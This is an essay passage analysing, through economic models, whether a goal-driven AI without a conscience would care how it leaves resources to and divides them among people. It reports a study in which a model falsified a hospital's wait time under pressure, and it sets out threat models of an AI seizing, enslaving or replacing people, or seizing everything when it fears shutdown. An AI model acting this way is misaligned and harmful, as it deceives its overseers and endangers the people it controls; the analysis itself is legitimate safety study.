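# Would an AI without a conscience care how resources are distributed among people?

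## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI without a conscience is one that gives human welfare and fairness no weight of their own, though it may understand both perfectly well. If such an AI gains from what people produce, would it have any reason to care how resources are distributed among them, and would that reason resemble fairness? Economists approach the question by studying rulers, employers and owners who looked after people in order to gain from them. Moral philosophers ask whether good treatment counts as fair when gain is the only motive.

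Suppose a machine wants only zinc, meaning that its choices steer towards zinc, whether or not it has feelings about the metal. It sits beside a mining town and gets its zinc from the townspeople, by buying it or taking it. It also controls the town's stores, so it decides who eats, which children go to school and who gets the good drill. Thompson's (2025) model in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* also uses zinc but treats humanity as a single player, whereas this town has many people, who differ from one another.

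In symbols, let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for what each townsperson gets, and let Z be the zinc that results. The machine's aim is then

U = Z(x₁, …, xₙ).

An agent with a conscience would have a second term,

U = Z(x₁, …, xₙ) + λF(x₁, …, xₙ),

where F measures how well or how fairly people fare, and λ is the weight the agent puts on that. For an AI without a conscience λ is zero. It isn't negative either. The machine has no pity, but it has no spite, and it doesn't prefer the rich to the poor or one family to another except where the preference brings in zinc. So the whole question is whether Z, on its own, gives the machine reasons to care about the x's, and which reasons.

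### Knowing what is fair and being moved by it

A machine with λ at zero may still know enough about ethics to predict exactly which division of food the town would call unjust, and why. *Orthogonality*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a mind that cares only about making tiny titanium cubes and yet "could ace a written exam on ethics". Its argument starts with a worker who badly needs money and can work out how to make and sell a great many cubes without caring about them. A second mind could have the same calculations directly determine its actions. It would have the worker's skill, and nothing about that skill would make it want something better.

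The general claim is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, which can serve any goal. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible and doesn't address how easy they would be to build. It has some exceptions, since a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. David Hume's view that beliefs move people to act only when joined with a desire supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire for something else could override them.

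Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this works only for a narrow notion of intelligence. They grant that skill in reaching a given goal can go with any goal. But people have a general intelligence, which a superintelligence would have more of, and it can also examine its own goals. A person brought up to count sand could one day ask whether counting was worth devoting a life to, and take up something else. People do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision. Müller and Cannon think that anyone who claims a general superintelligence wouldn't reflect on its goals, or would reflect and change nothing, needs to give a substantial argument, since it would outdo humans at nearly everything else.

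Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to change it. An agent that wants only paperclips will judge a proposed change of goal by how many paperclips would result, and an agent that stops wanting paperclips usually makes fewer of them. Dung also points to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it a numerical reward. Engineers can train the same kind of system to excel at very different rewards, including silly ones, so in practice the skill and the goal have separate sources. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce competence across the full range of real-world tasks. If it couldn't, there would be some goals that a very capable machine couldn't have.

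That reply seems to me enough for the zinc machine, which is defined as having one fixed goal. It is less reassuring about minds with several conflicting goals, because reflection could change how they resolve the conflict.

Present-day language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them. This claim is about one kind of AI, so it can be true without contradicting Bostrom's claim about what is possible. Researchers can test whether models that absorb human values also act on them.

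Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested small open models in *Principled Under Pressure*. Each model met the same situation twice, in separate calls, once as an observer asked which option was right and once as the person who had to choose. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency wait is thirty-eight minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs depends on reporting less than thirty. As an observer, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest figure. As the administrator, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios where the pressure had some effect, this model took the option it had judged wrong about one time in five, compared with one in ten when the researcher removed the pressure. Some of that one-in-ten rate arose because the model reasoned before judging but not before acting. In one group of scenarios, the choice was between favouring one's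 own circle and allocating things fairly. Pressure moved the model's choices away from its judgements there too, though the group had only 24 scenarios.

The more informative result for Heylighen's view came from two models built on the same Llama 3.1 weights, which were produced by training on text. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained those weights further. Meta's version showed the gap between judgement and action, while Ai2's showed no gap that the test could detect. So what a model learned from text didn't determine whether it would act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems that act as well as answer, reports that the gap widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents.

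None of these models is strictly an AI without a conscience. A model that follows its own moral judgement four times out of five behaves as though λ were above zero, though not reliably. The zinc machine is the limiting case, and it is useful because anything decent it does must come from Z.

### The butcher's reasons

A *final value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. The machine's only final value is zinc. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves another goal the agent has. For example, most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons.

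Adam Smith gave the best-known account of how much good such reasons can do. In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, in Econlib's text of *The Wealth of Nations*, he wrote that we get our dinner "not from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker", but from their regard to their own interest, so we talk to them about their advantages and never about our needs. The butcher may be kind, but his customers would still get their dinner if his λ were zero.

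A few lines later, Smith turns to the beggar, the only person who chooses to depend chiefly on other people's benevolence. Even the beggar trades, using money from one person to buy food and exchanging another's old coat for one that fits. But the money and the coat first came from charity, and a butcher with λ at zero has no charitable motive. Such a butcher has a reason to feed everyone who can pay and no reason to feed anyone who can't. If a customer runs out of money, the butcher no longer has a reason to feed them, whereas a butcher who valued the customer's welfare for its own sake still would.

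Instrumental reasons can also fail in a second way, because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help with most of what a person wants, but it can be sensible not to try for it, given the time it would take and the odds of failing. So to predict whether an agent will pursue something that would benefit it, we also need to know what pursuing it would take and what else the agent could do. A healthy, schooled town may well yield more zinc than a hungry one, but the machine has reason to bring that town about only if the extra zinc is more than it could get by using the same food and effort another way.

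### How much people keep, and who keeps it

How much the machine leaves to the town as a whole is easily confused with how that amount is divided among the people in it. Below, *distribution* means the second. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly notes that even where a market allocates resources efficiently, the resulting incomes may be more unequal than a society thinks desirable.

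The machine could have strong reasons to leave the town plenty, but only weak or plainly unfair reasons for choosing who gets it. Similarly, a dairy farmer who cares only about milk has every reason to feed the herd well, but no reason to keep a cow that has gone dry. The machine could also strip the town nearly bare and divide what remains evenly. An argument that a self-interested machine would not ruin humanity therefore leaves open whether it would care how resources are distributed among people.

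Much of the answer depends on three ideas from economics. The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, such as an hour of work or a meal. A machine that cares only about zinc will send each meal where it adds the most zinc. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a gain next period relative to the same gain now. At 0.9, a hundred kilos of zinc next year are worth as much to the agent as ninety today. Schooling a child uses food now and brings zinc only years later, so it makes sense only for a machine with a fairly high discount factor. *Leverage* is whatever people can do to make an agent lose something by treating them badly, such as withholding work, leaving, voting, punishing or rebelling. A miner who can walk out has some leverage, but the miner's bedridden father has little unless other people will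 act on his behalf.

### Three standards of fairness

Whether the machine's reasons resemble fairness depends on what fairness is, and people disagree about that. Three standards cover much of the disagreement. *Equal outcomes* means that people end up equally well off. *Priority to the worst off* means that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. *Reward for contribution* means that people receive shares in proportion to what they put in. All three contrast with the *output-maximising allocation*, the division that makes total production as large as possible.

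A small invented example shows how these ideas differ. The machine leaves twelve bowls of rice a day for three people. Ada is strong and digs 3 more kilos of zinc for each bowl she eats, up to nine bowls. Bram has a lung disease. He digs 4 more kilos for each of his first three bowls, but eating more than that doesn't help him dig more. Because of his illness, he also needs two bowls to benefit as much as the others do from one. Cora dug for thirty years and can no longer dig at all.

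| Standard | Ada | Bram | Cora | Zinc per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum output | 9 | 3 | 0 | 39 kg |
| Reward for contribution (today's zinc only) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 36 kg |
| Priority to the worst off | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 kg |
| Equal outcomes | 3 | 6 | 3 | 21 kg |

The machine gives the town twelve bowls in every row, so it is equally generous throughout, but in two of the rows Cora starves. The priority row assumes that a gain to someone half as well off counts double. At four bowls each, Bram is half as well off as the others, but another bowl would do him only half as much good, so the two effects cancel. Stronger priority would give Bram more rice, moving the division closer to the one in the last row.

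Equality and priority also differ on whether to give someone a benefit that takes nothing from anyone else. If a crate of peaches turned up that only Ada could eat, equal outcomes would count against giving it to her, because that would create inequality. Priority to the worst off would allow it, since Bram and Cora lose nothing.

Rewarding contribution is the principle closest to maximizing output here, and the two are easy to confuse. Ada digs 24 kilos of zinc on eight bowls and Bram digs 12 on four, so a two-to-one split matches their work. But Bram's fourth bowl adds no zinc. Rewarding contribution gives it to him because he has earned it, while the machine, which allocates each bowl only by what it will add to output, would give it to Ada. The difference is larger for Cora. Anyone who counts her thirty years underground as a contribution will think the town owes her dinner, but those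 years won't increase the amount of zinc dug tomorrow.

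## How much a self-interested ruler would leave to people

The zinc town example assumed that the machine left people twelve bowls of rice a day, however it divided them. A machine without a conscience might leave more, or nothing, and economists who study tyrants have a theory that helps predict which.

### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) describes a puzzle he found in a book about one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits his army suppressed, even though he stayed and kept taking their money while the bandits robbed a place and left.

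In Olson's explanation, a *roving bandit* takes everything he can, since whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect this grow little and save nothing, so the gangs soon find little to steal. A *stationary bandit* holds one territory and keeps other thieves out. He can rob next year's harvest too, so he gains more by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to plant. He will forbid murder and maiming, because they leave him with less to tax, and he will build a road if it raises the harvest enough.

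Olson calls a ruler's stake in a society's output an *encompassing interest*. The larger the ruler's share, the more he gains from any increase in output. A ruler who collects a third of any extra income will spend on public works until the last dollar adds three dollars to national income, because his share of that is one dollar. He won't fund a project that costs a dollar and adds two, although the country would gain from it.

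This restraint doesn't require affection. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A monarchist in a poor Italian village once said that a king owns his country as a man owns a house, and "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". Olson agrees that a king has reason to maintain what he owns, but points out that this king owns everything in the country, including people's labour, and charges the highest rent he can get for it.

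A self-interested ruler gains by leaving people their property only if he expects to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing anything worth more than a year's tax on it. If a miner's drill is worth 100 kilos of zinc and would bring in 20 kilos of tax this year, he takes the drill. People who fear seizure don't buy drills, so he would like to promise never to take them, but nobody can hold an absolute ruler to a promise. Olson thinks subjects therefore have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king", because a ruler who expects a long reign has less to gain from seizing their property.

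### The tax rate that brings in the most

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, put the theory into mathematics. For a simple example, suppose that the townspeople own the zinc they dig and the machine takes a fraction t of it. The more it takes, the less they dig, so output is 100(1 − t) kilos a day. The machine's takings are

R = t × 100(1 − t) = 100(t − t²).

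They are largest where the slope is zero:

100(1 − 2t) = 0, so t = 0.5.

If the machine takes 50% of what the town digs, the town digs 50 kilos, and the machine gets 25 and leaves 25. If it took 60%, the town would dig 40 kilos and the machine would get 24. The machine leaves people half because taking a larger share would bring it less.

Now suppose that the machine also earns 20% of the town's market income, by renting ore carts to the miners. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, writes a ruler's whole share of output as F + (1 − F)t, where F is the fraction earned in the market. With F at 0.2, the machine's income is

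100(1 − t)(0.2 + 0.8t) = 100(0.2 + 0.6t − 0.8t²).

Setting the slope to zero gives

0.6 − 1.6t = 0, so t = 0.375.

The town now digs 62.5 kilos. The machine gets 31.25 from its carts and tax combined, and everyone else keeps the other 31.25. If it had kept the tax rate at 50%, it would have had 30 kilos and everyone else 20. The machine cuts the rate only to gain the extra 1.25 kilos for itself, but everyone else gains 11.25.

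In this example, the best rate for any F up to one half is (1 − 2F) / [2(1 − F)], which falls to zero when F reaches one half. McGuire and Olson call a ruling group with a large enough stake "super-encompassing". Such a group taxes only to pay for public works, and Azfar and McGuire (2001) write in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that it treats powerless citizens as well as it treats itself. A machine with λ at zero could therefore tax people just as one with a conscience would.

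Only some kinds of income have this effect, so a world in which AI earns most of the income wouldn't necessarily have lower taxes. In the example, the machine's tax hurts its own business, because carts stand idle when miners dig less. Suppose it earned the same amount from a solar farm that ran without anyone's help. Those earnings wouldn't fall when the miners dug less, so its best tax rate would go back to 50%.

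The flat rate also protects people. McGuire assumes that the autocrat can't charge different people different rates, but an AI that knew each miner well might not have that limitation. Suppose the toil of digging y kilos is worth y²/200 kilos to the miners. They stop when the toil of one more kilo, y/100, equals the part of it they keep, 1 − t, which gives the same output of 100(1 − t). At a 50% tax they keep 25 kilos and their toil is worth 12.5, so they gain 12.5 by working. If the machine instead charges a fixed 50 kilos and leaves everything above that untaxed, the miners dig 100 kilos and keep 50, but their toil is also worth 50, so they gain nothing by working. The machine gets 50 kilos, twice what it got from the 50% tax.

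Azfar and McGuire model an autocrat who maximizes tax revenue minus spending on public works. Such a ruler spends until the last kilo brings back just one kilo in tax. At a 50% tax, that kilo must add two kilos to output. An AI with the same aim would build a pump that takes 10 kilos and adds 25 to output, because it would collect 12.5 in tax, but not one that adds only 15, which would return 7.5.

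Azfar and McGuire show that a perfectly democratic government that shares its territory with an autocrat will choose to do nothing, so a town council like theirs would not buy the second pump. Each kilo it raised on top of the machine's 50% would reduce people's income by two kilos, because they would dig less as well as pay more. The works bought with that kilo would add at most two kilos to output, and people would keep only one of them. But Azfar and McGuire assume that citizens have already settled how to divide things, so the council in their model has nobody like Cora to feed. A council that put feeding her above total income might still raise the tax.

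McGuire finds that a selfish autocrat can spend more on public works than a government acting for everyone, so generous public spending doesn't show that a ruler means well. Heavy taxes may leave people so poor that they work longer hours, and roads and schools raise output more when people work more.

### Four ways to restrain a superintelligence

Thompson applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that has no conscience, wants paperclips, and needs zinc to make them. For each of four situations, Thompson considers whether the AI would do better to pay for zinc or take it.

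People are in the strongest position where a government can punish theft. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and the government then chooses whether to respond. Responding takes money and effort, so the government will do it only if ignoring the theft would be worse. An AI that expects punishment buys its zinc. But if a theft causes a loss of 10 units and punishing it would cause a loss of 15, the AI can steal freely. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would take too many resources.

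Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can't stop it from stealing, but they can move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival that takes less, even if that rival is equally selfish. The game now repeats indefinitely, and if the AI ever takes everything, people leave for good. The AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay.

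If people can't leave, perhaps because the AIs collude or one dominates, the AI is Olson's stationary bandit. It can seize everything now or tax people moderately every year. Seizing everything gives people less reason to dig and may leave them without tools. Which option the AI chooses depends on its discount factor, as explained below.

Finally, Thompson considers an AI with only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future tax income to protect. People move first, and they dig only the zinc they need because the AI would steal a large surplus. The AI then has almost nothing to steal, and it can get more zinc only by paying in advance for zinc that people haven't dug yet. It will do this if β ≥ I/E, where E is its gain from trade, I is its gain from ignoring people and turning to other work, and β is its discount factor for the wait until delivery. If trade is worth 30 and ignoring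 people is worth 20, β must be at least 0.67.

People don't need a union to hold back in this way, because anyone who dug a surplus alone would lose it. But Thompson's game ends on delivery, before the AI could take back its payment, and it gives the AI no way to force anyone to dig. If the AI could take payments back, rice that people had already eaten would be a safer payment than a drill.

### How patient the AI has to be

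Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first year, s what it can take in each later year after that, and T its yearly tax. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Seizing is worth S now and s every year afterwards. The AI will tax if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging that gives Thompson's condition:

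δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose seizing everything brings the AI 100 kilos the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing brings 40 every year. By seizing, the AI gains 60 kilos now but loses 30 in every later year. It therefore taxes if 90δ is at least 60, which means a δ of at least about 0.67. At δ = 0.5, seizing is worth 110 kilos and taxing 80. At δ = 0.9, seizing is worth 190 and taxing 400.

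The same condition applies when there are rivals, with s as what the AI gets after people have moved away. In both cases, people are safer the more a seizure would reduce later production. If people kept digging after losing everything, making s 30, the AI would prefer to tax only if its discount factor were above about 0.86.

A discount factor threshold of 0.67, which may not sound demanding for a period of one year, requires more patience when damage takes longer to appear. If a period lasts fifteen years, roughly the time it takes a neglected child to grow up to be a worse miner, the same threshold is equivalent to about 0.97 a year.

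Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can keep backup copies and has no natural lifespan. But Olson's rulers turned to plunder when they feared losing power, and an AI could fear that too. Suppose it has a discount factor of 0.95 but sees a 30% chance each year that someone will shut it down or replace it. A kilo of zinc next year is worth only 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 of a kilo now, just low enough that it would seize everything. A successor that also wanted zinc would remove the problem, much as an heir does for a king.

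An insecure AI might also find it hard to reassure people. Thompson suggests that a powerful AI could gain by binding itself, for instance to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people would then dig more. Olson's objection applies here too. If nobody can overrule the AI, people have to guess whether it will keep its word, and those who guess it won't will dig less.

### Slavery, short-sighted AIs and AIs that need nothing

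Thompson treats an AI enslaving people as another form of encompassing interest. The AI would own people's output and pay them no market wage, but it would still lose by ruining them. A patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education wherever these increased what it could extract over the long run. Thompson concludes that self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty". The argument does not rule out cruelty that makes people produce more.

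Thompson also warns against a proposal to make AI safer by building systems that care only about the near future. Some researchers favor this because such AIs would have less reason to gather power or resist being switched off. Thompson replies that a powerful AI of this kind would have little reason to preserve people's ability to produce, so it might take resources in especially harmful ways. Both arguments can be right, since short-sightedness may make an AI less likely to become powerful but more dangerous if it does. Which effect matters more depends on how well the design keeps the AI from gaining power, and Thompson's model doesn't cover that stage.

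An AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to rob them, but it might still pollute their air or flood their valley. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay, argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. Thompson is more hopeful and borrows the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people who suffer from a harmful activity can pay for it to stop, if the deal doesn't cost too much to arrange and enforce. The worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But people can't pay an AI that wants nothing they have, so the proposal can work only for an AI that is nearly, but not completely, self-sufficient.

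### What the payoffs assume

In a Marginal Revolution post titled *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, the blogger recommended the paper as a serious model in a debate that the blogger thinks has had too few. The blogger added that readers might not agree and that no single paper is the last word, but didn't examine the assumptions, which several of Thompson's conclusions depend on heavily.

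For the cases with rivals and with a single dominant AI, Thompson assumes S > T > s > E. Buying zinc, worth E, is therefore the AI's worst option, worse even than stealing from people who have cut production. Thompson's finding that the AI never trades in these cases follows directly from this ranking. In the case of payment in advance, the order becomes S > E > I > s, with trade above stealing from people who produce little. If E and s had kept their earlier order, the AI would have robbed people of the little they had instead of paying for more. Thompson ranks theft so low here because the AI has better uses for the effort that stealing so little would take. But the same reason would seem to apply to an AI that has already taken everything its people had.

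A bigger gap is that the AI can't replace people. Olson's kings couldn't either. As the blog post *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023* observes, a dictator can't farm a million acres without bodies to do the work. A machine might build the bodies. Suppose that, for a single payment of 60 kilos, our machine could clear the town away and install equipment that would dig 50 kilos a year for it, starting at once. Here is the total value of each policy, in kilos, with the other numbers as before:

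| Discount factor | Seize everything | Tax | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **110** | 80 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 130 | **160** | 140 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | **440** |

Patience protected people from seizure, but too much of it now puts them in danger. An impatient machine robs the town, and a moderately patient one taxes it. Once the discount factor passes about 0.83, the machine prefers to pay for the equipment and get rid of everyone. Thompson argues in a footnote that even an AI better than people at mining would leave the mining to them and put its own effort to better use. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* counters that kind of argument by pointing out that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

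### Whether a machine would dare to become so strong

In most of Thompson's cases, the AI is already too strong for people to punish. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, asks whether a machine that wants only paperclips would let itself or its helpers become that strong. Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, where the strong can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always turn more resources into paperclips, it takes everything. It has no reason to hold back as a stationary bandit would, because the resources already exist and robbing people doesn't reduce them. How much the AI would leave to people therefore depends heavily on whether it wants something they have to make or something they merely own.

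A newly activated AI, however, would begin with no power to take anything. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. If the paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would become stronger than it and take its resources for other purposes, leaving no paperclips. The paperclip AI would therefore leave the specialist off, for the same reason that people are wary of switching on a superintelligence. It would still use research AIs, because they can't seize anything and it can withhold resources from them.

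One response is that a clever AI could design a loyal specialist whose goal was to gather resources and hand them over. Gans doubts this, because the specialist could never be certain its work was finished and could not undo switching itself off, so it might keep gathering power just in case. But Gans has no answer for an AI that can improve itself while keeping its original goal. If that is possible, the AI needs no helpers, and the original danger returns. The exception is serious because developers already train single models to become better at many things at once. Thompson sets Gans's argument aside for a similar reason, assuming an AI strong enough to control its helpers.

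Gans argues that such an AI would have to get its resources by trade, and concludes that it couldn't make humans worse off. This may hold for the people who trade with it. But if the AI buys most of a town's zinc, a roofer who needs zinc will have to pay more, so the AI could make some people worse off without robbing anyone.

### One player called humanity

The roofer's loss is easy to miss in these models because they don't distinguish one citizen from another. McGuire says the only distribution in the model is from citizens to the government, and treats the citizens as "a unitary monolith". Thompson likewise gives humanity a single set of payoffs. When the AI taxes 40 kilos a year instead of seizing 100, Thompson's mathematical inequality is the same whether the townspeople share the rest equally or one family gets most of it.

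*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses bees as an example of the strong protecting the weak out of self-interest. Humans could wipe out bees, but their understanding of pollination gives them a selfish reason to keep bees flourishing. This reason, like the dairy farmer's reason to feed the herd, doesn't extend to every animal.

McGuire assumes a flat tax, which seems to imply something about people's shares because everyone keeps the same fraction of what they produce. In the zinc town, Ada would keep half of her large output, Bram would keep half of his smaller one, and Cora, who produces nothing, would keep nothing. This matches the principle of reward for contribution, if only today's zinc counts as contribution. But a machine that could set a different rate for each person would have no reason to use a flat one.

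The restraints also work differently when humanity is treated as separate people. A government that weighs the harm of a theft against the cost of punishing it may well act if the AI robs everyone, but may do nothing if the AI takes only Cora's blanket. Ada can threaten to leave for a rival's territory because the AI would lose the 24 kilos of zinc she digs each day, but it would lose no zinc if Cora left.

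A ruler may even want particular people to be poor. In *Political Economy Lecture 2*, Acemoglu (2026) lists three reasons for a ruling elite to tax the middle class. The first is to raise revenue. The second is to lower the wages the elite pays its own workers, since rival employers hire less when they are taxed. The third is to stay in power by keeping potential challengers weak. A machine that hired miners and feared a revolt would have the second and third reasons to ruin a prosperous mine owner, even if the tax brought in no zinc.

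## Which people an output-maximiser would favour

A ruler who ruins a prosperous mine owner to stay in power gives up some output. Suppose instead that nobody threatens the AI, that it has a fixed stock of food to hand out, and that it cares only about how much people produce in total. It will then distribute the food to maximise output, and a little algebra shows who gets what.

The machine's tax rate doesn't affect this choice. If the machine takes half of what people produce, it still gets the most by maximising total production. The tax rate affects only how much food it puts into the stock.

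### Equal marginal products, unequal shares

Write f(r) for what a worker produces with r units of food, and f′(r) for the marginal product. Moving a little food from worker A to worker B changes total output by f′(B) − f′(A) for each unit moved. The machine keeps moving food while this is positive, so it stops where

f′(A) = f′(B).

The rule compares what each person's last mouthful adds to output, without requiring shares of any particular size. Someone whose first mouthful would add less than other people's last gets no food.

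Suppose an AI that maximises output divides ten units of food between two workers, each of whom produces √r from r units. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the marginal product, 1/(2√r), is the same for both workers only if their shares are equal. An equal split produces 2√5 = 4.47, while giving everything to one worker produces √10 = 3.16. The AI would therefore split the food equally, but only because doing so maximises output. If one worker already had nine units and the other had one, it would help the hungrier worker first, because extra food would add 0.5 per unit for that worker and only 0.17 for the other. An observer could easily mistake this for giving priority to the worst off.

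Now let the first worker be twice as productive, so that the outputs are 2√a and √b. Equal marginal products require

1/√a = 1/(2√b), so a = 4b.

The first worker is twice as skilled as the second but gets four times as much food, eight units against two. Together they produce 7.07, compared with 6.71 under an equal split. The first worker also produces four fifths of the output, so each worker's share of the food matches their contribution. This match results from the square-root curve, and it didn't hold for Ada and Bram. An equal split would reduce output by only 5% here, and an agent that gave fairness even a modest weight might well accept that loss.

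The rule breaks down when people need a minimum before they can produce anything. Suppose two workers share ten units, and each produces 10 with at least six units and nothing with less. At five units each, their marginal products are equal, because a slightly larger or smaller share changes nothing, but total output is zero. The machine has to compare whole divisions instead, and a split of six and four produces 10. The four units add nothing to output, so the machine would have no reason to prefer giving them to the second worker over giving them to the first or letting them rot. If they could fuel a pump that raised output, it would take them for that. With twelve units, six each would produce 20, and the machine would go back to equal shares.

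A third person who can't work would get nothing in the first two cases, because her marginal product is zero however little she has. Giving her one unit of food in the first case would leave nine for the workers, who would produce 4.24 instead of 4.47. An agent with λ above zero would weigh that loss of 0.23 against what the food would do for her, but an AI without a conscience would give no weight to her benefit. Even in the case with the minimum, where four units are left over and could feed her without reducing output, it has no reason to give them to her.

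### Feeding half the village

Economists developed the case with a minimum to explain poor farming villages. Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1957 that badly fed labourers do so little work that an employer may gain by paying them more. James Mirrlees and Joseph Stiglitz turned the idea into formal models in the mid-1970s. Stiglitz wanted to explain why hired labourers in poor countries earn a positive wage when one would expect unemployed people to offer to work for less.

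Bliss and Stern (1978), in *Productivity, Wages and Nutrition*, distinguish the hours a labourer spends in the field from the hours of effective work those hours produce. Some invented figures show why the distinction matters.

| Bowls a day | Effective hours | Bowls per effective hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | **0.80** |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 0.92 |

An employer who wants to spend as little as possible per unit of work pays four bowls, even if people would work for two. This is an *efficiency wage*, a wage set above the lowest that workers would accept because the higher pay makes them produce more. The employer minimises w/h(w), where w is the wage and h(w) is the effective work done at that wage.

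Suppose the village has ten people and the machine has twenty bowls. Giving everyone two bowls would yield ten effective hours of work. Giving five people four bowls each would yield twenty-five, so the machine feeds five and leaves the other five with nothing. Those five can't get work by offering to do it for three bowls, because each hour would then take a full bowl and the machine already gets an hour for less. Once it has forty bowls it can feed everyone properly, and beyond that it does best by sharing equally. Tilenbaeva (2023), in *Topics in Development Economics*, draws the same conclusion for a household of two. Below a certain total income, the household has more capacity for work if one person eats everything than if both eat equally, and above that income equal shares give more.

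The human body makes this plausible. A man of 65 kilos uses about 1,700 kilocalories a day at rest, according to the United Nations' food agency, and studies of West African farming put hoeing at 274 an hour and felling trees at 502. The first 1,700 kilocalories he eats each day mostly keep him alive. But the body has reserves, as Tilenbaeva points out, and people can draw on them for a while. The minimum is therefore less sharp than in the worked example, and a machine with a low discount factor could get a season's work out of people while slowly starving them.

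The machine can leave all the people it feeds with the same amount to eat, even when some have food of their own. Suppose that some workers have gardens that yield a bowl of food a day. The machine pays them three bowls and the others four, so that each worker eats four. Bliss and Stern prove that, in general, an employer who hires both kinds of worker brings them to the same level of consumption, since otherwise it could shift food from one to the other and get more work from the same amount of food. A welfare office that tops up low incomes would do much the same. However, the employer hires everyone with a garden before anyone without, because they need less food from it, so the people who have nothing are the most likely to go unfed by the machine. Bliss and Stern also compare two separate villages and find that workers in the village with land eat less than workers in the landless one.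 Employers in the village with land already pay less for each effective hour of work, so they gain more by hiring another worker than by feeding their current workers well.

Inequality raises output in these models only while food is scarce. Dasgupta and Ray (1987), in *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment*, show that certain equalising transfers increase total output and employment if a society's assets are neither large nor small. Suppose the village has forty bowls, one man has twelve of them, and nobody can do more than seven effective hours of work however much he eats. The other twenty-eight bowls feed seven people, and two go without. Moving eight bowls from the rich man to those two reduces his work by two hours and increases theirs by ten. With only twenty bowls, equal shares would ruin everyone's capacity to work, and with two hundred, nobody need go hungry.

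Ordinary employers may not feed people as well as these models suggest. Tilenbaeva notes that a worker whom one employer has fed well may leave for another, since employers will bid up the wages of anyone visibly healthy. The first employer then loses the benefit of the food it paid for. A machine that taxed the whole town would still benefit when workers changed jobs, so Olson's encompassing interest helps the hungry here, at least those who can work. Slave owners had a similar reason to feed their workers, since they had to buy replacements, but it did little for enslaved children.

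Families face the same calculation, and Tilenbaeva lists those who lose by it as women and girls, the old and the infirm. In her figures, widows die at about three times the rate of married women, and they do especially badly in households that neither they nor their sons head. This suggests that output isn't the whole explanation, because a widow is no more productive in her son's house than in her brother-in-law's, though she may have more say there. The evidence on women's food is disputed. Women eat between 11% and 44% less than men, depending on age. The gap vanishes when researchers compare intake with official requirements, but the economist Amartya Sen objected that those requirements are based on underestimates of how heavy women's work is.

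### Schooling and wasted talent

A school fee is like the six units of food, because paying half of it buys no schooling. In *Income distribution and macroeconomics* (1993), Galor and Zeira showed that when schooling can't be bought in small amounts and people can't borrow freely, the initial distribution of wealth affects a country's output in both the short and the long run.

Suppose that schooling costs 10 kilos of zinc and adds 14 kilos to what a child will later earn. A family with savings gives up 10% interest, so the real cost to it is 11 kilos and it pays the fee. A family with nothing has to borrow at 60% and repay 16, so it doesn't. A family with b kilos of its own faces a cost of

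1.1b + 1.6(10 − b) = 16 − 0.5b,

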